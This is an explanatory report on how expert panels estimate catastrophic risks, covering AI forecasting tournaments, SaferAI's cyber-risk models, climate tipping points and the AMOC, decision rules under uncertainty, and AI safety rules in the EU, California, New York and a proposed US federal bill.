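Cross-validation is a fairer test because it uses some seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the result. Abigail Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 for 33 studies, using 80% of the questions to set the weights. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 on a score that multiplies calibration by informativeness. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of such a lopsided result would be about 1 in 1,000. However, the advantage came from narrower ranges, which made the weighted panels roughly twice as informative as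 the equally weighted ones on the remaining questions, but somewhat less well calibrated. That may be acceptable to an engineer who needs a usable estimate, but it is less attractive for accepting a catastrophic risk, where a range that is too narrow can hide the danger.

Weighting experts' judgements seems most useful when some of the experts are unreliable. In a test on panels of language models, *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that equal averaging was competitive when every member was strong but fragile when unreliable members joined.

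### Panels on extinction and epidemics

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament on existential risk with 169 participants, who were either domain experts or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

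Later events have also not shown which group to trust. The two groups did about equally well overall on 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert answered 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about problems with laboratory experiments. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

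The panel's headline estimate of 0.3% would have met a regulatory limit of 1% for that year, but its estimate for the conditions that already existed would have exceeded it. An organiser can therefore get a misleading answer from people who understand epidemics well but whose knowledge of AI is out of date.

FRI also asked about residual risk. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if the models also had safeguards against misuse and companies that sell synthetic DNA were required to screen customers and orders.

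A newer FRI panel predicted a result that researchers could soon measure. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from mid-2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the results with forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives the share of novices who completed all three core tasks.

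| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts, though the comparison is rough because there were only 17 of them. Experts in the earlier study underestimated how fast AI would improve, while forecasters in this one overestimated how much it would help novices. No simple correction, such as doubling every estimate, would fix both errors.

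*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent panel, a three-round Delphi study in late 2025 in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks. The panel gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations continued as they were. With practical safeguards, all 24 still had more than a 5% chance. Either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, which is a much lower threshold than extinction.

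Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion. It does not mean the true risk has a 95% chance of being in that range, and a larger panel could narrow it without anybody learning more about AI.

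### SaferAI's attempt to build up the risk from parts

In its pilot, SaferAI tried to connect scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking problems, to a real harm. It told participants that a criminal group with no AI had a 25% chance of creating the malware. For each of five Cybench problems of increasing difficulty, participants estimated how much that chance would rise if the problem were the hardest that the group's AI system could solve.

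The experts discussed the problems in two separate groups. For the hardest problem, the three remaining members of one group gave final answers of 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two remaining members of the other both gave 38%. The first group thought that a system that could solve this problem would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the second thought that neat puzzles are a poor guide to messy real attacks. More puzzles would not have resolved this disagreement, and Murray and colleagues recommended trials that measure what people can do with AI.

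The later study built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing several steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it.

The nine experts estimated values for only one model, which covered ransomware attacks on small companies. It had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so a full set required 50 estimates per person, each with a range and reasons. For the other eight models, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and one human specialist reviewed the results.

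In seven of the nine models, the AI of 2025 increased the expected damage. It appeared to reduce it in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off the large losses that had raised the average. Where the two kinds of panel covered the same attack, they gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was larger, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think that publishing them lets critics see where they disagree.

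### Turning the answer into a criterion

A rule such as "the panel must find the risk below 1 in 1,000" needs to specify whether it applies to the median expert's best guess, the mean, or the 95th percentile of a distribution that combines everyone's uncertainty. In FRI's panel of 77, the median estimate for a large outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, but a quarter of forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. With a limit of 0.5%, the risk would be acceptable if judged by the median but not by the upper quartile. Using a high quantile is more cautious, but it may block an activity whose risk is small because the experts know little about it.

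The example criterion at the start required a median below 1 in 100,000 from twelve specialists, with no single estimate above 1 in 1,000. The second condition takes account of a worried minority whose estimates may not affect the median, but it makes the result depend on the size of the panel. Suppose that a tenth of all qualified people think the risk exceeds 1 in 1,000. A random panel of five has a 41% chance of including at least one of them, and a panel of twelve has a 72% chance. A developer could therefore improve its chances of meeting the criterion by consulting fewer people. If the rule allowed up to two such estimates among twelve, a random panel would exceed that limit only about 11% of the time.

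The choice of panel members can matter more than any formula. In SaferAI's pilot, the median for the hardest problem was 70%. Replacing one member of the more worried group with someone who shared the other group's view would have cut it to 38%. A company that picks its own panel could lower the median this way without asking anyone to lie. A regulator could draw names at random from a published pool, or let each camp nominate members, and require the organiser to disclose how many people refused. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* wanted outside evaluators to be able to challenge developers' risk models with independent information. They also warned against letting one organisation work for a developer and later audit it.

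When experts split into camps, their average estimate may be one that nobody holds. A cautious rule would require each camp's median to be below the limit. By the tournament's figures, extinction risk would not meet a limit of 1% by 2100, because the AI experts' median was 3%, even though the superforecasters' median was well below 1%. Such a rule needs a minimum camp size, or two people could block acceptance of any risk. The organiser could also ask both camps in advance which observation would change their minds. After FRI's forecasters saw the laboratory results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of outbreak risk moved much closer together, although the median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

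When a release depends on a panel's answer, members may also misstate their estimates to influence the decision. Someone who wants to stop the release can raise an arithmetic mean almost at will by giving a very high number, and someone who wants it to go ahead can lower a geometric mean by giving a very low one. The median limits both tactics. Publishing each member's reasons, with or without names, would make extreme answers easier to challenge.

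Expert estimates also need an expiry date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers' median date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2061, in results published in 2018, to 2047, in a 2023 survey. Workshop participants thought new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable model, should trigger an update, because a fixed schedule could be too slow.

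### Objections to relying on experts

Cooke's model requires seed questions, but there are no past AI catastrophes to ask about. Organisers can instead ask about related subjects, as FRI did with the laboratory trial. The 15 forecasters who were most accurate about the trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. But they still disagreed widely about outbreaks, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70. No practical number of seed questions could show whether someone can tell a 1 in 10,000 risk from a 1 in 100,000 one, for the same reason that testing can't establish very small probabilities.

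Lorenz and Fritz propose weaker checks that any reliable estimator should pass. Its estimates should be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and they should respond sensibly to new evidence. Panels of language models predicted AI systems' scores on hacking tests well, but did much worse when the researchers hid the systems' identities. The panellists' stated ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. These checks can identify an unreliable panel, but passing them only indirectly supports its estimate of a catastrophe's probability.

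Experts may also share information, training and interests, so that adding more of them brings little new evidence. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, then n experts are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, twelve experts are worth about 1.8, and 272 are worth just under two. Anonymous first estimates and members from different fields should reduce the correlation, and declarations of interest would at least show where to suspect it. Simulated experts are especially vulnerable, since several personas of one model have the same training. SaferAI found less variation among them than among people. There is also an awkward circularity in asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are.

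Breaking a risk into steps can multiply errors, as it did in the assessment of the Kansas laboratory. Suppose a model multiplies ten factors, and experts typically misjudge each by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, many cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 9. If they are all in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 1,024. Errors about AI may well be in the same direction, because a system that is unexpectedly good at writing malware will probably also be good at avoiding detection. Accounting for this would require estimating the correlation between each of the 45 pairs of factors, and most current models assume independence instead.

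Defenders reply that experts can answer a narrow question more easily than a broad one, and that a reviewer can find a mistake in the answer. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a small test in which SaferAI sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved one reviewer and attacks without AI, for which there is a historical record. The paper also concedes that finer steps can leave out routes that an expert would have included in a broader estimate. An organiser can guard against this by also asking for the overall estimate directly and investigating any large difference from the one calculated from the steps.

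Workshop participants pointed out that models of selected scenarios may give only a lower bound on the risk, which can show that the risk is above a limit but never that it is below one. The organiser could ask the panel to estimate the risk from the unmodelled scenarios too, but the experts would have even less evidence for that estimate than for the others.

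## Climate tipping points: elicited ranges and temperature limits

A panel on climate tipping points let its members answer with a probability range as wide as they liked, or decline to answer, whereas most panels on AI asked each expert for a best estimate, however little evidence the expert had. Governments agreed on a limit for temperature, which scientists can measure, without using a probability of tipping.

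### Why the probability is so hard to estimate

*Tipping points ahead?* quotes the climate scientist Tim Lenton and colleagues, who define a tipping point as a threshold at which a tiny disturbance can change the whole state of a system. The Greenland ice sheet may have one. As the ice melts, its surface sinks into lower, warmer air and melts faster, so beyond some point the loss could continue without further warming. According to *Extreme Events Contributing to Tipping Elements and Tipping Points*, such changes are not easily reversed, and recovery may take much longer than the approach to the threshold.

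Another candidate is the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), which carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back at depth. Warmer air takes less heat from the water, so less water sinks. A weaker current brings less salt north, which makes the water there lighter and could weaken the current further.

No one has ever observed a collapse of the AMOC. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports what 61 experts agreed on when they met in June 2026 to discuss whether one could happen. Direct measurements cover only about 20 years, which is too short to separate human-caused weakening from natural variation. The evidence that the AMOC collapsed completely during the last ice age is also less robust than scientists once thought.

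Some researchers look for early warnings instead. A system close to a tipping point should recover more slowly from small shocks. In a simple model, each year's departure from normal is a fraction a of the previous year's, plus a random shock with variance σ². The variance of the departures is then

σ² / (1 − a²)

As a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, so larger and longer swings could signal danger. But if 20 yearly measurements give an estimate of 0.5, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, and larger shocks would also produce larger swings. Workshop participants broadly agreed that such signals are not yet fit for use on the real ocean, partly because of false alarms.

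Models can produce a probability of tipping, but its meaning is doubtful. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* uses a simple model of four tipping elements, run with 11,000 combinations of settings for each temperature path. Its "tipping risk" is the percentage of runs in which at least one element tips, so it depends on which settings the researchers considered plausible, and how plausible. *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management* reports a 24.8% chance that Greenland would pass its threshold this century under a 1.5°C goal, but warns that such results depend largely on the assumed probability distribution.

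### Lower and upper probabilities

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, asked 52 scientists for lower and upper probabilities that warming would trigger each of five transitions by 2200: a near-shutdown of the AMOC, the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of at least half of the Amazon rainforest, and a shift towards permanent El Niño conditions. Nine declined to give any probabilities, which left 43 respondents.

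The two bounds describe which bets an expert would accept. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the AMOC shuts down, and an expert's bounds are 0.2 and 0.7. The expert would buy the ticket for 20 cents or less, sell it for 70 cents or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between. Bounds of 0 and 1 express complete ignorance, whereas an expert with a best estimate of 50% would buy the ticket at 49 cents.

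The intervals were very wide. A third of them covered at least half of the range from 0 to 1. To combine them, Kriegler and colleagues averaged the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately, using only the experts who rated their own knowledge of a transition most highly. They had no good grounds for weighting these experts equally, so they also calculated the most extreme averages possible if each expert's weight could be anything from zero to double an equal share. The lower bound for each transition then came roughly from the less worried half of the experts. They also allowed for the effect of one transition on another, and obtained these bounds on the probability of triggering at least one of the five:

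| Warming above the level of 2000 | Equal weights | Weights from zero to double |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2°C | 10% to 86% | 0% to about 100% |
| 2°C to 4°C | 36% to about 100% | 16% to about 100% |
| More than 4°C | 69% to about 100% | 56% to about 100% |

The world had already warmed by about 0.6°C by 2000, so the middle row corresponds to roughly 2.6°C to 4.6°C above pre-industrial levels.

Even an interval as wide as 16% to 100% can settle some decisions. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would avert $100 billion of damage if a transition would otherwise occur. It pays for itself if the probability of a transition is above 10%, which is true throughout the interval. Experts who put the probability at 20% and 90% can therefore both support it, whereas a single figure of 55% would misrepresent both views and invite an argument about the figure. If the precaution costs $30 billion,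 the probability must be above 30%, so the interval leaves the decision open.

The result can show that an activity fails a risk limit but never that it passes, as with a risk model that covers only some scenarios. Warming of 2°C to 4°C, for example, fails any limit below 16%. A safety regulator might accept a test that can only fail an activity, but such a test would make little sense for an activity that society could not stop even if it failed.

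The lower bound may also be too high. Participation was voluntary, which may have attracted worried scientists, and asking about a disaster can make it seem more probable. Kriegler and colleagues reply that experts could express doubt with a lower bound of zero, and did so in a third of their answers for medium warming. But some experts refused to give a probability because they thought the event remote, and leaving them out may have raised the average. The answers will also be hard to check later, because a transition counts as triggered once it becomes inevitable, which may be centuries before it is complete.

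### Ice sheets and the upper tail

Ten years later, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked 22 experts how much melting ice would raise the sea (*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, 2019). A planner choosing the height of a sea wall can use the answer directly. For warming of 2°C by 2100, the panel's median was 26 centimetres and its 95th percentile was 81 centimetres. For 5°C, they were 51 and 178 centimetres.

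The organisers weighted the experts' answers with Cooke's classical model, and Cooke was a co-author. The experts' calibration scores on 16 seed questions differed by up to a factor of about 10 million. Eight experts received all the weight, and the cutoff that gave the best score would have left only two. The organisers also discarded answers from two participants who had misunderstood the definitions or the baseline.

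The panel was more uncertain than a similar one in 2012, even though models and observations had improved. Scientists had discovered new ways ice might collapse, so they could no longer rule out very large losses. A developer or regulator who relies on a high percentile should expect that good research can make a tolerable estimate intolerable without changing the median.

Much of the danger is in the extreme values. For 5°C of warming, the 83rd percentile for 2200 was about 2.5 metres and the 95th was 7.5. These values also depend on how analysts interpret the experts' answers. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet* tried three interpretations and found that the projections depended considerably on the choice, particularly in the tails. Bamber and colleagues nevertheless recommended that planners consider a total sea-level rise of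 more than 2 metres by 2100. Planners need only judge such a rise plausible to follow that advice, and the exact percentile matters less if engineers can raise a sea wall later.

### The IPCC's likelihood and confidence scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses two scales for uncertainty. Its likelihood terms are probability ranges. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "unlikely" at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Its confidence terms, from "very low" to "very high", describe how much good evidence supports a finding and how far experts agree on it. The IPCC tells readers not to interpret confidence as a probability.

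Scientists can use both scales on one subject. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* cites the IPCC's 2021 projections for sea level in 2100. On a high emissions path, processes that models capture with medium confidence would probably raise sea level by 0.55 to 0.90 metres. The 83rd percentile is 1.61 metres on a still higher path when the projection includes poorly understood ice processes, in which the IPCC has low confidence. A reader who saw only the first range would not know that this larger rise is possible.

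The wording on the AMOC shows what happens when authors move from one scale to the other:

| IPCC report | Abrupt change or collapse of the AMOC before 2100 | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| 2013 | Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| 2019 (oceans and ice) | Very unlikely, with medium confidence | 0% to 10% |
| 2021 | Medium confidence that it will not happen | None |

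A government could have applied a 10% limit to the first three findings, but not a 1% limit, because "very unlikely" covers both 9% and one in a billion. The 2021 wording cannot be compared with any limit. It is probably more honest, because it doesn't imply that the probability is known, but it is less useful to a regulator.

Research since then has not restored the number. For a long time, many scientists suspected that climate models made the AMOC too stable. Then a 2025 analysis extended model runs to the year 2300. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026), in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, recount that the deep circulation vanished in every model with the highest emissions, and in at least one model under every emissions scenario. They now ask whether the models have become too unstable. Observations show no clear downward trend, and some of the models warm too much in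 response to carbon dioxide or to cleaner air. (The IPCC's statements stop at 2100, so collapses in later centuries do not contradict them.)

*Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026) puts the start of a collapse at about 2.5°C of warming, which the world could reach around 2060, compared with an earlier estimate of 4°C. The experts at the June workshop broadly agreed that the AMOC will weaken but disagreed about whether it already has and whether realistic warming could tip it. Many of the experiments behind the idea of tipping add fresh water to the North Atlantic in a model, and according to the workshop report, they are a poor guide to a collapse that carbon dioxide might cause.

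### A limit on temperature

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The agreement sets no maximum probability for the collapse of an ice sheet or an ocean current. Temperature is a measurable substitute for those dangers, much as an AI system's capabilities are a measurable substitute for the risk it poses.

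Global temperature datasets disagree by about hundredths of a degree, whereas expert estimates of the probability of tipping differ by tens of percentage points. Hausfather's *State of the climate* (2026) gives a January to September average of 1.45°C above pre-industrial levels, and the World Meteorological Organization's *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning* (2026) gives 1.47°C. Such small differences still affect the odds that 2026 will be the warmest year on record, which Hausfather, comparing six datasets, puts at 97% in one and below 20% in another.

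The agreement doesn't specify how many years to average. Scientists usually take about 20, so that one hot year does not count as a breach. A 20-year average centred on 2026 will not be complete until about 2036, so on a strict reading, scientists would confirm a breach roughly a decade after it happened.

Governments needed probabilities again when they asked how much carbon dioxide they could still emit, because the warming caused by each tonne is uncertain. Warming rises roughly in proportion to total emissions, by about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, with an IPCC likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. If 0.2°C of warming remains before the limit and other gases are ignored, the central figure allows 0.2/0.45 trillion tonnes, or about 440 billion, for a 50% chance of staying below the limit. A chance of about 83% requires using 0.63°C, which allows only about 320 billion. In its 2021 report, the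 IPCC put the budget for 1.5°C from the start of 2020 at 500 billion tonnes for a 50% chance and 400 billion for 67%. The difference of 100 billion tonnes is about two and a half years of emissions.

These percentages are usable because decades of measurements constrain the link between emissions and warming. But they are probabilities of staying below a temperature, and the world might still lose an ice sheet while staying below it. *Tipping points ahead?* reports that early assessments placed tipping points above 5°C, while recent ones allow for thresholds between 1°C and 2°C. If the recent assessments are right, some thresholds may lie below the Paris limit.

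Temperature may also be an incomplete substitute. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026), a text from Utrecht University, explains that the AMOC may have no fixed breaking point, because its survival could depend on how fast the Earth warms. Two warming paths that both peak at 2°C, and so meet the same temperature limit, could then carry quite different risks.

### What happened at 1.5°C

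2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. No rule required any country to act in response. The limit applies to averages over decades, so one year above it was not a breach, but the long-term average is also nearing the limit. Human-caused warming is now close to 1.4°C, and Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* reports a World Meteorological Organization forecast of a three-in-four chance that the average for 2026 to 2030 will exceed 1.5°C. Hausfather projects about 1.7°C for 2027 alone, because of a record El Niño.

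In September 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) said that the world must now approach 1.5°C "from above", according to Eos' *The world will overshoot 1.5°C and must now remove carbon*. In October it called the breach of 1.5°C "imminent and unavoidable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). In UNEP's new best case, warming peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C around mid-century and then falls.

Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces UNEP's summary, gives that path a 66% chance of keeping to that peak and about a 50% chance of being back at or below 1.5°C by 2100. UNEP also changed the path against which it measures the shortfall in countries' plans, and published the results for both paths. The most ambitious pledges for 2035 fall 16 billion tonnes a year short of the new path, compared with 25 billion for the path UNEP used in 2025. More than a third of the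 gap disappeared because the old target had become impossible.

IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* estimates that reversing each 0.1°C of overshoot means permanently removing about five years of current carbon dioxide emissions. Returning from 1.8°C to 1.5°C would therefore mean removing about 15 years' worth. A tipped ice sheet may not recover even if the temperature falls again, so a limit that permits a temporary breach protects less against tipping than the original limit did.

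At the UN climate conference in Antalya in November, UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026) expressed deep concern about the coming breach and resolved to limit its size and duration. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the final version of the proposed pact, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels, and the conference ended without a pact, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Outsiders could see that the temperature limit was being missed, but the limit did not constrain any particular decision because no country had agreed in advance what it would do in that case.

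### Decision rules that need no probability

A government without a usable probability must still choose a policy. Decision theorists have proposed rules for this situation, and an example with invented costs shows how they differ. The costs, in trillions of dollars, include both the policy and the damage. The government does not know whether a tipping point lies at a high temperature or a low one.

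| Policy | Cost if the threshold is high | Cost if it is low | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow cuts | 10 | 100 | 100 | 45 |
| Medium cuts | 20 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Fast cuts | 50 | 55 | 55 | 40 |

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, picks the policy with the best worst case. Here it picks fast cuts, whose worst case is 55 trillion dollars. The rule suits irreversible catastrophes, but its choice depends only on the worst case. Fast cuts save 5 trillion if the threshold is low and waste 30 trillion if it is high, and maximin would still pick them if they saved only one dollar when the threshold is low. The economist John Harsanyi objected that anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street.

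Maximin's recommendation also depends on which disasters people consider. In AI, one side can describe a catastrophe that follows from releasing a model, and the other can describe one that follows from letting a careless rival take the lead. If both end in extinction, the worst cases are equally bad and maximin gives no reason to prefer either option.

Minimax regret, proposed by Leonard Savage in 1951, selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much more a policy costs than the best one for the same threshold. If the threshold is low, slow cuts cost 100 and fast cuts cost 55, so slow cuts have a regret of 45. The rule selects medium cuts, whose maximum regret is 10. But adding an option that nobody wants can change the selection. Suppose a fourth policy would cost 90 if the threshold is high and 15 if it is low. The maximum regrets become 85 for slow cuts,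 45 for medium, 40 for fast and 80 for the fourth policy. The rule now selects fast cuts, although the costs of medium and fast cuts have not changed. A lobbyist could exploit this by proposing a suitable policy.

If the government had a probability p that the threshold is low, it could minimise the average cost. Slow cuts would be best if p is below 20%, medium cuts between 20% and about 86%, and fast cuts above that. A range for p can therefore be enough to choose between them. If experts agreed only that p was between 25% and 80%, medium cuts would be best throughout that range. A lower bound of 36% would rule out slow cuts, but a lower bound of 16% would not. Kriegler and colleagues give both of these lower bounds for medium warming, and the two differ only in how they weighted the experts.

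In robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed for long-term policy, analysts look for a policy's weaknesses instead of searching for the best option. They simulate the policy in thousands of possible futures, identify the conditions in which it misses a stated goal, then revise it and try again. If the goal is to keep the cost to 65 or less, slow cuts fail when the threshold is low, while medium and fast cuts succeed either way. The analysts might then look for a version of slow cuts that could speed up if the ice began to move.

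Defenders value this method because people who disagree about probabilities can still agree on the conditions under which a plan fails. However, its results depend on the goal. If the goal is lowered from 65 to 55, only fast cuts succeed. The results also depend on which futures the analysts simulate. A policy that succeeds in 95% of them would have a 95% chance of success only if every simulated future were equally probable and the analysts had left none out.

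## What laws and codes require developers to state, and who may check it

Somebody still has to choose the goal for decision rules like these. Laws in Europe, California and New York leave that choice largely to AI developers but require them to write it down. Several proposals in Washington would give the government more of the choice.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms these models could cause. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a developer has obeyed the Act.

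A developer that signs the Code must adopt risk acceptance criteria and may proceed with a model only if the model's risks meet them. Every signatory must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For these, the criteria must include tiers defined by what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for all four. A developer may add estimates of risk to a tier, but one that set only a probability target would not comply. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, and the developer must estimate when its models will reach that tier.

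The tiers must also be "measurable", which the Code's glossary does not define. On an ordinary reading, someone must be able to test whether a model has reached the tier. A score of 80% on a named set of virology problems would qualify. "Significantly helps a novice" would probably qualify only if the developer also named a test and a passing score. The Code's testing rules support this reading because they require results that other researchers could reproduce. The requirement applies only to the tier, so people can still disagree about whether a model in that tier is safe enough.

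Developers must apply their criteria with a safety margin that allows for the possibility that the model will improve after the assessment, that the tests understated its ability, or that people will get around the safeguards. Suppose a tier starts at 80% on some test, and a developer's past tests have understated its models' scores by up to 15 percentage points. The developer should then treat a score of 65% as reaching the tier. The Code gives no such figures and requires only an "appropriate" margin.

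The developer must then justify how its criteria ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. This is somewhat circular, because the Code defines "acceptable" only through the developer's criteria. A reviewer can find that a justification is badly reasoned, but not that the risk exceeds a stated limit. Developers must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but they may give the probability simply as "unlikely".

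CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves but must set it in advance, which prevents them from adjusting it when they want to release a model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also considers this an improvement on deciding at the time of release. The protection is limited, because a developer can approve its first framework as late as two weeks before the model goes on sale and can revise it later if it records what changed and why.

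The Code exempts developers from its rules on protecting a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. This is reasonable for a single model, since a thief would gain little, but the exemption can cover more models each time somebody releases a better one for download.

### What the AI Office receives

The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, gets far more evidence than the public does. Under the final text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must send the Office its full framework within five business days of approving it. The developer must also send a report on each model by its release, or up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim report and the Office believes it is acting in good faith.

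The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are and what would invalidate the argument. It must include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each test, and the Office can ask for more. Only national security laws can justify redactions.

Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one that already counts as safe, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. A developer that found nobody qualified must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

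According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026 by requesting information, obtaining access to models or recalling them. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission needs experts to use these powers well. The chairs who led the drafting urged it to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and to recruit more like Britain's AI Security Institute, which uses headhunters and offers unusually high pay.

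### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

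The law is much less precise about probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of such an incident and gives no figure for "material". It also sets no level of risk above which a model may not be released. A large developer must publish a framework that describes its thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for a developer's failure to follow its own framework. This gives voluntary promises legal force, but a company with lax thresholds can comply more easily. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

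New York's legislature came closer to setting a risk acceptance criterion. In June 2025 it passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to replace much of it, including the ban, with text based on California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. Neither state's law specifies an acceptable probability, and New York's abandoned ban did not define "unreasonable" numerically.

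A developer can write one framework for both Europe and California. METR (2025) published an example based on the two texts. In it, a developer compares its risk assessment with its tiers and checks its safeguards against the measured level of risk.

### The American federal proposals

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

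As in California, the bill gives an exact size for the harm but no probability. "Imminent" describes when a harm may happen rather than how likely it is. Suppose that, with a model's help, terrorists would have a 1 in 20 chance of making a weapon that kills a million people, but would need two years. The expected toll is 50,000 deaths, a thousand times the number in the bill, yet a court might well decide that the danger was not imminent.

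The burden of proof matters as much as the wording. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make the case for stopping a release. If the evidence were unclear, the release would go ahead. Under the EU Code, the developer has to justify proceeding, so unclear evidence should count against release, although the developer makes the first judgement.

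Anthropic's draft would rely on independent evaluators, who would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Critics objected that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic called the proposals sensible, but agreed to rewrite the part that would override some state laws.

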